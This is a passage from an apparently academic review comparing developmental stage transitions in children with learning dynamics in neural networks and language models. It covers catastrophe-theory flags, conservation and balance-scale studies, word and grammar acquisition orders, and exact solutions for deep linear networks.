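| Hysteresis | The switch up and the switch down happen at different values of b | Yes |
| Divergence | Children who start almost alike end up in different states as a rises | Yes |
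| Anomalous variance | Answers fluctuate more near the switch, and rare strategies appear | Yes |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance has an unusually large effect near the switch | Probably |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery from a disturbance takes longer near the switch | Probably |

Divergence is the least familiar of these. Two hypothetical children both have a = −1, but one has b = 0.01 and the other has b = −0.01. They start at almost the same level, X = 0.01 and X = −0.01. If a rises to 3 for both, the first child ends near X = 1.73 and the second near X = −1.73.

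Fast continuous growth can produce both a sudden jump, as in van Geert's growth equation, and bimodality. If the growth is brief, few children in a large sample are partway through it when tested, so the scores form two clusters. Van der Maas and Molenaar therefore called these two flags necessary but not sufficient.

Some of their other judgements have held up less well. Anomalous variance, divergence of linear response and critical slowing down all follow from the flattening of a valley, so these three flags are not independent pieces of evidence. With a = 3, the curvature of the lower valley falls from 6 at b = 0 to about 1.2 at b = 1.9. Recovery then takes about five times as long, a small change in b moves X about five times as far, and the variance grows about fivefold. A valley can also flatten without disappearing. With a = −0.1, the curvature falls from 3.1 at b = 1.1 to 0.1 at b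 = 0, so recovery becomes 31 times slower even though there is no bifurcation.

In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) found the same in a model of plants under grazing. They raised the grazing pressure under three settings, in which the vegetation collapsed abruptly, declined sharply but continuously, or declined gradually. In all three, fluctuations grew and successive measurements became more alike, though less steeply in the gradual case. Slowing down shows that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, and it can precede a smooth change as well as a jump.

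Anomalous variance is also hard to interpret on tests made of right-or-wrong items, because the variance of the scores can peak without a sudden jump. If a child has probability p of answering each of six items correctly, the variance of the score is 6p(1 − p), which rises from 0.54 at p = 0.1 to 1.5 at p = 0.5 and then falls. A child whose chance of success grew smoothly would therefore have the most variable scores when p = 0.5. Van der Maas and Molenaar knew that variance depends on the score and looked for other measures of instability. Inaccessibility, hysteresis and divergence remain the flags best able to distinguish a jump from smooth growth.

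### Eleven sessions of a conservation test

Van der Maas and Molenaar tested the same children often to catch the change as it happened. They put a computer in each of four classes at one school, and 101 children aged 6 to 10 took a conservation test on these computers in up to 11 sessions over seven months. In a separate check, the computer test and a standard interview agreed for 79 of 94 children on whether the child was a conserver.

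Each session had six main items. In three, the amounts were equal but the water ended up at different heights, and in the other three, the amounts differed but the heights ended up equal. Children who judged by height would get all six wrong, and conservers would get all six right. Two easier items helped identify children who were guessing.

Van der Maas and Molenaar called 31 children transitional because they used both the height rule and the correct rule at some point during the seven months. In 24 of these children, correct answers rose sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks. The 70 children in the other groups showed no significant improvement.

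The 24 children improved at different times, so averaging their scores would have made the rises look gradual. Van der Maas and Molenaar therefore aligned the children's curves at the point where each one rose. They fitted a regression with two terms, a straight line and a step that was 0 before the rise and 1 after it. Together the terms explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The step had a t-value of 20.25, while the line's t-value of 1.565 was not statistically significant. The step also explained more of the variance than a sixth-degree polynomial.

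This regression is much weaker evidence than its t-value suggests, because the researchers had already selected children with a sharp rise and aligned their curves at that rise. Suppose a child's ability climbs evenly over four sessions, while luck adds or removes a correct answer here and there. One gain between sessions will look larger than the others by chance. Aligning many such children's curves at their largest gain groups the lucky gains together, which makes the combined curve steeper than the growth in any child's ability. The sharp rises themselves are probably real, because luck can hardly turn six wrong answers into six right ones. To measure how sharp they were, the researchers could have used half of the items to find each child's rise and the other half to test for it.

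The regression also left out the most important alternative, a steep but smooth curve. Van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledge that a continuous acceleration could explain their data, since the sessions may have been too far apart to show it. In van Geert's equation, any growth rate above about 1.5 per week would produce most of the increase within three weeks.

Their best reply is the case of one child who changed within a single session. The child had used the wrong rule in every earlier session, switched to the correct rule during a pause of about 30 seconds between two parts of the test, and used it from then on. This is hard to describe as growth over weeks. But it is only one child, and even a very fast change does not show that the values in between are unstable.

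The test itself could also have made the scores jump, since a single change of rule turns every answer from wrong to right. Van der Maas and Molenaar reply that a set of right-or-wrong items usually gives a continuous scale, and that other tests of this kind produce a single cluster of scores. Van der Maas describes more direct evidence from another version of the task, in which children predict how high the water will stand in the second glass. Their predictions formed two clusters even though they could choose any level.

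The search for anomalous variance gave mixed results. The researchers repeated some items to see whether children contradicted themselves, but children who had been guessing or using irrelevant strategies did this more than transitional children. Transitional children also did not stand out in how often they alternated between strategies. They did stand out in using the unusual strategy of answering "equal" to every item, including those where the amounts differed. They accounted for 15 of the 27 times this happened, and seven of them did it just before they began to conserve. Perhaps they had discovered that pouring does not change the amount and applied this too widely. But the strategy made up 6.0% of the transitional children's responses and 5.1% of those in the small group of guessers and irrelevant responders, so it may partly reflect confusion.

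### Looking for hysteresis

Van der Maas and Molenaar also tried to produce hysteresis, using an idea from P. F. W. Preece, who had proposed an earlier cusp model of conservation. An experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10 centimetres long, then 20, 40 and 80, and then folded it back through the same lengths. At each length, the child compared its weight with that of an untouched ball. A longer sausage is more misleading, so its length serves as a control parameter that the experimenter can increase or decrease. One child said the weights were equal up to 40 centimetres and switched to a wrong answer at 80. On the way back, the child kept the wrong answer at 40 and returned to "equal" only at 20.

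Of the 65 children, 47 gave the same answer throughout, and 43 of those were correct. Among the rest, Van der Maas and Molenaar counted 11 patterns of hysteresis or a single jump. These came from eight children, because they tested some children more than once. They describe the results as inconclusive. In the individual answers, however, only two of the 11 patterns contain the delay that the cusp predicts. In five, the child switched early in both directions, which is the reverse of hysteresis. In one, the child switched at the same length both ways, and the remaining three each contain only one switch. A computer version with liquids produced four hysteresis patterns and two single jumps among 80 children.

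Few children should show hysteresis, because the theory predicts it only during the transition. Random disturbances can also hide it by causing early switches, as in the finger experiments. If the disturbances are strong enough, the switch happens at the same point in both directions. Failing to find hysteresis therefore doesn't refute the cusp, but it doesn't support it over a smooth curve either, since both can produce that result.

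A delay can also occur because people may notice a change but be slow to report it. Ploeger, van der Maas and Hartelman addressed this by showing adults flashing lights that seemed to move either vertically or horizontally. Participants answered only after each trial ended, and the researchers varied trial length to locate the switch. Van der Maas reports that hysteresis remained. Such a test is harder to run on children's reasoning because a child may simply repeat the last answer.

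Piaget's interviews included a cruder test of stability, in which the interviewer argued for the opposite of the child's answer. Van der Maas and Molenaar interpret this as a push towards another stable way of reasoning, which succeeds only if the child has one. But a child who gives in may also just be agreeing with an adult.

### Reasoning by analogy

A sudden change in conservation performance could be peculiar to that task. Hosenfeld, van der Maas and van den Boom (1997), in *Detecting bimodality in the analogical reasoning performance of elementary school children*, looked for the same kind of change in geometric analogies. In a typical item, children must work out what belongs with a small circle if a small triangle belongs with a large triangle. A child who understands the relation draws a large circle. Other children draw something that merely resembles the small circle.

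The researchers reanalysed six sets of scores from four samples of children. A model with two clusters of children, each with its own chance of success, fitted every set better than a model with one cluster. In the largest sample, about a quarter of the children had an 11% chance of solving an item and the rest had an 80% chance. In another sample, some of the children had to think aloud as they worked. A larger share of these children than of the control group belonged to the high-scoring cluster, but each cluster's chance of success was nearly the same in both groups. This is what we would expect if thinking aloud moved children from one rule to the other rather than improving everyone a little.

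These results do not establish two stable states. Hosenfeld and her co-authors note that a mixture of two groups can fit well even when the combined scores have a single peak, so they also looked for two visible peaks. Their largest sample included children from second, fourth and sixth grade, and that age range can create two clusters even if no child changes suddenly.

*Indicators of discontinuous change in the development of analogical reasoning* (1997) was a stronger test. It followed 80 children aged six to eight, who took an analogies test eight times in six months. The evidence was strong for bimodality and weaker for inaccessibility. Transitional children showed sudden jumps, and near the jump they became less consistent and took longer to solve the items.

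The longer solution times served as the measure of critical slowing down. The term usually refers to slower recovery from a disturbance, but no one disturbed the children and timed their recovery. The children may have taken longer because they were hesitating between two strategies. That hesitation is consistent with two competing attractors, but also with a child gradually learning a new method and still finding it laborious.

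The conservation and analogy studies make it likely that children change strategy rapidly in both tasks. A Piagetian stage would also require many related abilities to change together. Van der Maas notes that children can learn to conserve number two years before they learn to conserve volume, which contradicts the stage theory. He also often looked for multiple clusters in measures of arithmetic learning but never found convincing evidence of them. This supports the method, because it shows that tests for the flags can come out negative.

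### Later statistical tests

Visser and Speekenbrink (2014), in *It's a Catastrophe!*, replaced some of the judgements by eye with formal model comparisons. To test for bimodality, they compared a model with two hidden states to a regression in which performance improves smoothly with age. The two-state model fitted a set of balance scale data much better. To test for divergence, they asked whether the two states move apart as a control parameter changes. They illustrated this with a survey of political attitudes, in which people who cared more about politics held more opposed views. The two-state model fitted the survey data only slightly better, scoring 4162 against 4165 on a measure where lower is better.

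Their test of hysteresis uses a *hidden Markov model*, which estimates how likely a person is to switch from one hidden state to another at each step. An adult judged whether strings of letters were words while the experimenters gradually changed the reward from favouring speed to favouring accuracy and back. On a scale from 0 (only speed rewarded) to 1 (only accuracy rewarded), the person became likely to switch from fast guessing to careful answers at 0.46, but to switch back only at 0.21. A model that forced the two switching points to be equal fitted significantly worse.

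This is much clearer evidence of hysteresis than the clay experiment provided. It came from hundreds of trials with one person, and the experimenters set the control parameter. But it concerns how an adult trades speed for accuracy within a session, not how a child acquires a new way of reasoning. Visser and Speekenbrink stress that a test of switching needs sequential observations of the same individual, so testing many children once each is not enough.

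Researchers can also fit the whole cusp to data. The software package *cusp* (Grasman, 2024) does this and compares the fit with those of a straight line and a logistic curve. The logistic curve is the smooth alternative that was missing from the regression on the 24 children. Van der Maas applied the method to older conservation scores from 560 children aged 4 to 8. In the best-fitting cusp, age changed *b* while *a* stayed constant.

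### Control parameters that nobody measured

Age is a poor control parameter because it only measures elapsed time. The original model instead used two psychological causes. *Cognitive capacity* helps a child to conserve, while *perceptual misleadingness*, the degree to which the water's height misleads the child, makes conserving harder. In this cusp model, b corresponds roughly to capacity minus misleadingness, and a to their sum. Two stable states therefore exist only when both are high and the child is in conflict.

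Van der Maas and Molenaar did not measure how misleadingness or capacity changed as the children grew. To get the usual order of development, they had to assume that both start low, that misleadingness rises before capacity, and that misleadingness finally falls again. The model does not imply this sequence. If the sum of the two causes stayed low, the model would predict smooth development. It can therefore fit either sudden or smooth development until someone measures the causes independently.

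They acknowledge that their choice of control parameters is "not fully justified" and that they have no evidence for capacity in particular. The clay experiment did vary misleadingness, but only within one sitting. They suggest giving children a second task at the same time, which should reduce their capacity and make some of them suddenly fall back to the old rule. That would be a good test, because simple growth models do not predict that a slight extra load will cause a sudden loss of skill.

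Researchers can look for most of the flags without knowing the control parameters, because these flags concern only the child's answers. Van der Maas and Molenaar regard this as an advantage. But testing for hysteresis and divergence, two of the flags that best rule out smooth growth, requires knowing the control parameters. Researchers who don't know them have to rely mainly on flags that smooth growth can also produce, and on inaccessibility, for which the evidence in children is weaker.

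In his Santa Fe Institute chapter, van der Maas calls such models phenomenological, meaning that they assume the shape of the cusp rather than derive it from a mechanism, and he considers it debatable whether he proved Piaget's stage theory. He contrasts these models with the physics of water, where an equation for the molecules' behaviour can be rewritten as a cusp and shows how temperature and pressure enter it. No one has a comparable equation for a child's reasoning. Researchers do know the equation that governs neural network training, and in simple cases they can use it to work out which quantities act as control parameters.

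## The same test given to children and to networks

In 1989 the psychologist James McClelland trained a small neural network on the balance scale, another of Piaget's tasks, and its answers seemed to develop in stages, as children's do. Psychologists later gave children and the network the same kinds of items and looked for the same catastrophe flags in both. This makes the balance scale the most direct test of whether ideas about stage change in children also apply to networks.

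### The balance scale task

A child sees a beam with evenly spaced pegs on either side of its pivot. The experimenter blocks the beam so it can't tip, puts identical weights on one peg on each side, and asks whether the beam would tip left, tip right or balance if the block were removed. The correct answer comes from multiplying the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot and comparing the results. For example, a side with three weights on the second peg would go down against a side with one weight on the fifth, because six is more than five.

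In 1976, Robert Siegler described children's answers with four rules. A child using Rule I compares only the number of weights. A child using Rule II also compares the distances, but only if the numbers are equal. A child using Rule III always considers both, but has no consistent way to decide when they conflict. Rule IV is the correct method, multiplying weight by distance on each side, which few people use even as adults.

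The dispute concerns the change from Rule I to Rule II, where the Amsterdam group saw the clearest evidence of a jump. *Distance items*, which have equal weights at unequal distances, show which of the two rules a child is using. A child using Rule I says the beam will balance, while a child using Rule II says the side with the more distant weights will go down.

### McClelland's network

*A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes the network, which has 20 input units. For each side of the beam, five units represent the number of weights, from one to five, and five represent their distance, also from one to five. The ten weight inputs feed two hidden units, the ten distance inputs feed two others, and all four hidden units feed two outputs, one for each side. The researchers count the answer as "left goes down" if the left output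 is above 2/3, "right goes down" if it is below 1/3, and "balance" if it is in between.

The training set contains all 625 combinations of weights and distances, plus nine extra copies of every item in which the distances are equal. Of the resulting 1,750 items, 1,250 have equal distances, which is partly why the network learns to use weight before distance. McClelland chose this imbalance to produce that order, and it isn't clear that children favour weight for the same reason. Distance may be harder for them to take in, because it depends on the positions of both the pivot and the weights.

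The network's sensitivity to distance grows through small changes in its connections, and nothing in the network corresponds to a rule. The growth speeds up because strong connections into a hidden unit make the connections out of it change faster, and vice versa. The same happens in deep linear networks, whose learning can be calculated exactly.

The scoring then makes this growth look more abrupt. If the output for the correct side on one distance item rises by 0.02 on each pass through the training set, from 0.60 to 0.68, the values up to 0.66 count as "balance" and 0.68 counts as correct. The answer changes from wrong to right in one step even though the output rose steadily.

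### Looking for the flags in the network and in children

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) repeated McClelland's simulations in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* and applied tests from catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that networks of this kind cannot reproduce the positive results from children. Gobet writes in *Simulations of Stagewise Development with a Symbolic Architecture* that the network's change from Rule I to Rule II lacked bimodality, an inaccessible region and a sudden jump.

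In a 2001 study, Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas then looked for the flags in 314 primary-school children. Their main test had nine distance items with two weights on each side. From item to item, the weights on one side moved outwards until the difference in distance had grown from one peg to five, then moved back in. A larger difference is easier to notice, so some children close to the transition might begin to use distance partway through. Under the cusp model, they should then keep using it at differences where they had ignored it before.

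Seven children showed this hysteresis. Another 26 showed a sudden jump: they began to answer correctly at some point and continued to the end. Eleven showed a graded pattern, switching to the correct answer and back at the same difference. Most of the others used one rule throughout. In a control test, the difference stayed the same while the weights changed from black to white and back. No child showed hysteresis in this test, and nine showed a jump.

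The children answered a mixed set of items before and after the main test. Their scores clustered around the values expected from Rule I and Rule II, with fewer scores in between. The researchers found no divergence. They had predicted that the two clusters would be more distinct with five weights on each side than with one, because more weights make weight harder to ignore, but the scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

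Schapiro and McClelland gave the original network almost the same items. They trained ten networks and tested each one after every pass through the training set from the 5th to the 60th, which gave 560 test sessions, each treated as one child. The scores formed two clusters, but no session showed hysteresis or a sudden jump, and 91 showed the graded pattern.

The lack of hysteresis was inevitable. The researchers froze the network's connections during testing, and the network had no randomness, so any given item, such as one with a difference of two pegs, had to produce the same answer on the way out and on the way back. The result therefore doesn't show whether the network had developed smoothly or suddenly during training.

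Raijmakers and colleagues had reported no bimodality in the same model, so whether this flag appears depends on details of the test. Schapiro and McClelland pooled sessions from well before and well after the change, which adds scores at both ends of the range. One of their tests also had six distance items, all with the same difference in distance, and a network whose sensitivity grows gradually will start to get such similar items right at nearly the same time.

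### Adding noise and attention

Schapiro and McClelland then made two changes to how the network behaved during a test. They added a little random noise to the input of each unit, and they let the network's attention to weight and to distance change from item to item. The activation of a hidden unit became

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × net)),

where net is the unit's total input and g, the *gain*, represents attention. The two weight units share one value of g and the two distance units share another. After each answer, the program adjusted both gains to bring the outputs closer to a clear-cut version of that answer. For example, it treated outputs of 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right as "left goes down", whose clear-cut version is 1 and 0, and changed the gains to reduce the gap.

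This produces hysteresis without any change in the connections. The network first answers "balance" to a distance item with a small difference. At a larger difference, the output crosses 2/3 and the answer becomes correct. The adjustment after that answer raises attention to distance, so the output can remain above 2/3 when the difference shrinks again.

| Result | 314 children | Original network, 560 sessions | Extended network, 1,680 sessions |
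|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 7 (2.2%) | 0 | 34 (2.0%) |
| Sudden jump | 26 (8.3%) | 0 | 87 (5.2%) |
| Graded pattern | 11 (3.5%) | 91 (16.3%) | 92 (5.5%) |
| Two clusters of scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divergence | No | No | No |

The extended network closely matches the children's rate of hysteresis, but its jumps are smaller. In 82 of its 87 sudden jumps, the switch came at a difference of two pegs, where a slight rise in attention is enough to change the answer to the smallest difference. It never jumped at a difference of four, the largest it could represent. Of the children's 26 jumps, 11 came at a difference of four or five.

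The scores before and after the main test show a similar gap between the children and the network. Of the 54 children who began with a typical Rule I score and improved, 31 reached an intermediate score and 20 went straight to the typical Rule II score. Of the network's 65 comparable sessions, 58 reached an intermediate score and only seven went straight to the Rule II score. Schapiro and McClelland describe the large changes in children as relatively rare, which is true of the whole sample but not of the children who improved. An intermediate score is ambiguous, because a child who has adopted Rule II but slips on one distance item also gets an intermediate score.

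### Why the flags do not settle the mechanism

The Amsterdam group regarded hysteresis as sufficient evidence of a discontinuous change. In the extended network, hysteresis comes from small adjustments to continuous quantities, so finding it in children does not show that they replace one rule with another.

A model that treats the use of distance as all-or-none can produce the same patterns. Van Rijn and colleagues built one in ACT-R, a general model of human thinking that combines explicit rules with continuously varying levels of activation. It uses distance only if that idea's activation crosses a threshold, and each use makes the next one easier. A small boost gives the graded pattern, a medium boost gives hysteresis, and a large one gives a sudden jump. Schapiro and McClelland point out that no one had compared this model's rates with the children's, so it was unclear which account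 fits better.

Gobet's program is the opposite case, a model that changes in discrete steps but fails the tests. It uses symbols rather than connection strengths and learns by growing a tree of yes-or-no tests, adding a branch when an item does not match what it has stored. Gobet analysed four runs that passed through Siegler's first three rules. The scores showed no clear bimodality and no inaccessible region, and a regression like the one van der Maas and Molenaar used on conservation found no significant jump. Four runs are too few to rule out a jump. Still, the flags can be absent from the scores of a model that is not a neural network, even one that learns in discrete steps.

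The extended network doesn't prove that children change gradually either. Its answers alter its attention, which then alters its later answers. Such feedback can create the two stable states that the cusp model assumes. Schapiro and McClelland conclude that their network has no true discontinuity because most of its changes are small. But they did not hold the items fixed and calculate which states of attention are stable, so they may have added a small bistable process to a network that otherwise learns gradually.

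A break or some unrelated questions could help separate the explanations. Correct answers should continue afterwards if the child has adopted a new rule, but the effect should fade if the child was answering correctly only because the last few items drew attention to distance. It would also help to count children who switch back early, at a larger difference than the one where they first answered correctly. Random slips in a child with graded sensitivity should produce these early switches about as often as late ones, which happen at a smaller difference. The published counts list only the late switches, so any early ones are among the 50 children whose answers fitted no named pattern.

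All of this concerns a test that lasts a few minutes, in which Jansen and van der Maas varied how noticeable distance was in the items. Development instead changes the child's ability to notice distance. The cusp model assumes that both changes are movement along the same control parameter. For the network, testing and training are clearly different, since only training changes the connections. To look for hysteresis in training, researchers could gradually increase the share of training items in which distance matters and then reduce it again. The network would show hysteresis if it kept Rule II at a share too low for it to have learned the rule initially. Schapiro and McClelland did not run this experiment.

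### The Amsterdam group's case against the network

Two years before the extended network appeared, Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser of the Amsterdam group argued in *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (2007) that McClelland's original network does not follow rules even approximately. They used *latent class analysis*, a statistical method that sorts children or test sessions into groups by their pattern of answers. The method recovers Siegler's rules from children's answers but not from the network's. A different network, which adds hidden units as it learns, produced some of the rules, along with others that no one has found in people.

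Schapiro and McClelland reply that the method assumes distinct groups and that its results can change with the constraints researchers impose. They also cite experiments in which children gave graded answers and seemed to combine weight and distance by degrees.

Jansen and colleagues' other objection is stronger. Children can move to Rule II without being told the correct answers, which the original network could not do. In their study of 420 children, some worked through distance items in which the difference in distance increased. An estimated 46% of the Rule I users in this group moved to Rule II, whether or not the experimenter showed them the correct answers. Only 6% did so after control items for which they were not shown the answers. Across all conditions, 35 children moved from Rule I to Rule II, and 29 of them still used Rule II two weeks later.

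The extended network can improve without correct answers, but it cannot reproduce an improvement that lasts two weeks, because the researchers reset its attention at the start of every session. For such an improvement to last, the change in attention would have to alter the network's connections. Schapiro and McClelland tried letting the network's own answers change its connections, but the results matched the children's less well.

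Not every transition lasts, though. Of 23 children who moved from Rule II to Rule III, 19 had gone back to Rule II after two weeks. Jansen and colleagues note that ordinary networks do not revert in this way unless further training changes them.

### A network with a real bifurcation

Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, tried to supply the bifurcation they thought earlier models lacked. *Adaptive resonance* networks sort unlabelled patterns into categories. An input activates a layer of feature units, which activates a layer of category units. The active category sends back the pattern it has stored. If that pattern matches the input well enough, the two layers keep each other active and the connections between them adjust. Otherwise, the network suppresses that category and another becomes active.

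The category units excite their neighbours and inhibit units over a wider range, much like the points in the dynamic field model. Raijmakers and Molenaar used the range of inhibition as a control parameter. When the range is large, one unit suppresses all the others and represents a category alone, whereas a small range leaves several units active and spreads each category over a group. As the range rose from 0.7 to 10 in a layer of 25 units, the number of active units fell from 12 to none, apart from one small rise. A mathematical analysis located bifurcations at which stable patterns of activity appear or disappear.

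They then set the range to 1.3 and gave the network four patterns to sort. Each pattern activated six or seven category units, and the two most similar patterns shared five of their seven units. The network could not have represented this similarity with single-unit categories. A gradual change in one quantity had therefore altered how the network could store what it learned, without adding any units.

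This is a bifurcation in the strict sense, with a control parameter that the researchers could set, but learning does not produce it. They chose the range by hand and kept it fixed while the network learned. The network also sorted patterns rather than solving balance scale problems. The researchers acknowledge that the spread-out categories would need to be more powerful than the single-unit ones, which they had not shown, and that the connections would have to grow during learning.

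Raijmakers and Molenaar point to a model of connection growth by van Ooyen and colleagues, in which neurons extend their connections depending on their own activity. As the connections grow, average activity suddenly rises. The control parameter depends on the behaviour it changes, as in Lewis's argument about neural cooperativity, yet the bifurcation is well defined. However, the model doesn't perform a cognitive task. Raijmakers and Molenaar add that building a network that learns a realistic task through a bifurcation seems extremely difficult, because bifurcations involve instability.

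### The order and pace of word learning

Researchers who compare children with language models usually ask a simpler question than those who run balance scale studies. They ask whether both learn things in the same order. To answer this for words, they need an "age of acquisition" for each word in both children and models. For children, it is usually the age at which half of them say the word. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen's *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) defined a counterpart for models using *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word where it occurs. Surprisal falls as the model learns to predict the word, and the age of acquisition is the training step at which a smooth curve fitted to the surprisal values crosses a cutoff.

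Children and models both learn words in an order that depends on how common the words are, so a similarity between the two orders could come from the language itself. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested for any further similarity by first predicting the age at which children learn each word from its frequency, its word class and how concrete its meaning is. Adding the order in which models learned the words did not improve the prediction. The score, on which lower is better, rose by 0.66, and only a fall of more than 2 would have counted as an improvement.

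The same work trained models on the language that individual children heard and tested whether the models could identify which words each child said. The models did slightly better than guessing, but word frequency alone did slightly better than the models, and their advantage disappeared once the analysis took frequency into account. This test covered only 20 children, but the larger comparison is enough to show that learning words in the same order is, by itself, poor evidence of learning them in the same way.

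The pace of learning differs too. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary reports from parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, a child's ability θ grows with age t as

θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H,

where ξ is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ a reference age and H a constant for waking hours. The odds that the child says a word are exp(θ − δ), where δ is the word's difficulty. If κ is 1, every hour of experience counts equally. If κ is larger, later experience counts for more.

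The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a 12-month-old has a 0.1% chance of saying a particular word. With κ = 1, doubling the child's age doubles the odds, so the chance at 24 months is about 0.2%. With κ = 10.6, the odds rise about 1,550-fold and the chance is about 61%.

Frank also trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Within a training run, estimates of κ for individual words clustered around 1, which indicates no acceleration. The estimates also showed no acceleration across separate models trained on increasing amounts of text. The same method gave high values of κ for children.

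Frank suggests that children's learning speeds up because their memory and processing mature and because the language they already know helps them learn more. Models trained in the usual way do not mature, though they might benefit somewhat from prior knowledge. The study did not test either explanation experimentally, and parents' reports also reflect how well a child can speak. The acceleration shows that children's vocabulary growth and the models' learning curves follow different laws, even when the models learn from speech addressed to children. It is not evidence of a bifurcation, because θ rises smoothly at every age.

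### The order of grammar

In the best-known comparison of grammar, *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models on the same Wikipedia text from different random starting points and tested each every 100 steps. They compared the results with speech samples from 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. Children produce simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "what", then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". In 46 of the 48 models, scores on the matching tests reached their learned level in the same order.

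If each model had picked one of the six possible orders at random, about eight would have matched the children. But the models shared a design and a training text, so they were likely to resemble one another whether or not they resembled children. Across the 64 tests the models learned, the order in one model correlated at 0.743 on average with the order in another. The comparison with children uses a single sequence of three items, which would match by luck one time in six. Evanson and colleagues also note that simple sentences are both more common and less complex than nested ones, and their study cannot separate these causes.

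The models began to improve on nearly all the tests within the first 300 steps, but at different speeds. They therefore learned the skills in parallel, rather than one after another as "stages" suggests. Researchers seldom have enough measurements to tell whether children also learn this way.

The models also did not always learn the grammar that a test was meant to measure. The tests checked whether a verb agreed in number with its subject. A model can get "the cat of the lady is hungry" right by matching the verb to "lady", the nearest noun, but that shortcut fails on "the cats of the lady are hungry". The models did no better than chance on relative clauses where the shortcut fails. By this measure, they therefore reached the children's third stage without the grammar that defines it. A version of GPT-2 trained on far more text did much better on these items.

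*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) raises a broader doubt about such tests. It reports that simple baseline models could match language models trained on child-sized amounts of data, and that common tests of grammar cover too narrow a range of sentence structures.

### "Babbling", syntax and semantics

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that language models learn in three phases like those of human language development: babbling (random output), then syntax, then semantics. The review attributes this to Chang and Bergen, and its reference list cites Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. Chang and colleagues did observe that models generate short repetitive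 phrases before longer and more coherent text. But they describe learning differently, saying that models learn short word sequences early and then gradually refine the rarer ones.

Infants babble to practise making sounds. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) describes how they progress from single vowel-like sounds to repeated syllables such as "bababa", and how they learn from noticing what they have produced. A language model early in training produces poor text that may resemble babbling, because it has not yet learned which words follow which. Researchers generate this text only to see how training is going, and the model does not learn from it.

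Models also pass through an early phase with no obvious counterpart in babbling, when they have learned how common a word is but do not yet use the context to predict it. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) found, as Chang and Bergen had, that learning curves for words tend to level off for a while at the surprisal expected from word frequency alone. For example, a word that makes up one in a thousand words of the text then has a surprisal of about 10 bits, whatever comes before it.

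The proposed order, syntax before semantics, has not held up either. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on speech to children, conversations between adults, books and periodicals, or Wikipedia. They tested verb meaning by checking whether a model preferred a sentence with a suitable verb, such as "sit out here by me on the other stool", to the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". They tested syntax through subject-verb agreement. On all four kinds of text, the models improved on verb meaning while agreement was still near chance. After one pass through the speech to children, the models scored almost 80% on verb meaning and under 60% on agreement.

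This contradicts a fixed sequence of syntax before semantics, but it doesn't establish the reverse. When Padovani and colleagues shuffled the words within each training sentence, final accuracy on verb meaning for speech to children fell 13 percentage points from 92.9%. The models therefore used word order, which is part of syntax, to learn what verbs mean. Agreement is one narrow measure of syntax, and a model may use other aspects of grammar long before it passes a test of agreement. The researchers caution that the trajectories depend on the choice of measure.

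## Exactly solvable models of learning

For a few simple networks, researchers can solve the equations of training and see exactly why learning pauses and then speeds up. Two theories account for such stages. In the theory of deep linear networks, training slows near a saddle point of a fixed loss landscape. In singular learning theory, the solution that an idealised Bayesian learner prefers changes as the amount of data grows.

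### A network with two weights

A linear network only multiplies and adds, so extra layers do not let it compute anything new. Multiplying by two numbers in turn is the same as multiplying once by their product. But extra layers do change how the network learns, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the whole course of that learning in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

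The smallest example takes a number x, multiplies it by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. Its output is ax, where a = w₁w₂. Suppose the correct output is always sx, so that s is the strength of the relationship the network has to learn. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

L = ½(s − w₁w₂)².

Gradient descent in very small steps then changes the weights as follows, where τ sets the timescale:

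τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂).

Each weight multiplies the other's rate of change, so neither changes much while both are close to zero. If they start out equal, they stay equal. In that case a = w₁² and da/dt = 2w₁ dw₁/dt, which gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀ and ends at s:

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ)].

This is the logistic equation that van Geert used for children's skills, with a growth rate of 2s/τ and a ceiling of s. Van Geert assumed the equation, whereas Saxe and his co-authors derived it from the learning rule. Their version also predicts that a network learns strong relationships sooner than weak ones, because s sets both the ceiling and the growth rate.

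With s = 1, the solution gives these times:

| Starting value of a | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.4τ | 3.5τ | 4.6τ |
| 0.000001 | 5.8τ | 6.9τ | 8.0τ |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2τ in both cases. A smaller starting value only lengthens the plateau before the rise. On a graph of the whole run, the network with the smaller starting value seems to improve more suddenly, although it improves at the same speed.

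### Why the plateau needs no bifurcation

The loss has no slope at w₁ = w₂ = 0, but it falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. The point is therefore a saddle, and a network that starts near it learns slowly at first.

A bifurcation would need a control parameter, and the obvious candidate is s, which experimenters can set through the data. But if they train many networks to completion with slightly different positive values of s, each one ends at a = s, so a gradual change in the data brings only a gradual change in the outcome. (A penalty on large weights can add a threshold, which matters for grokking.)

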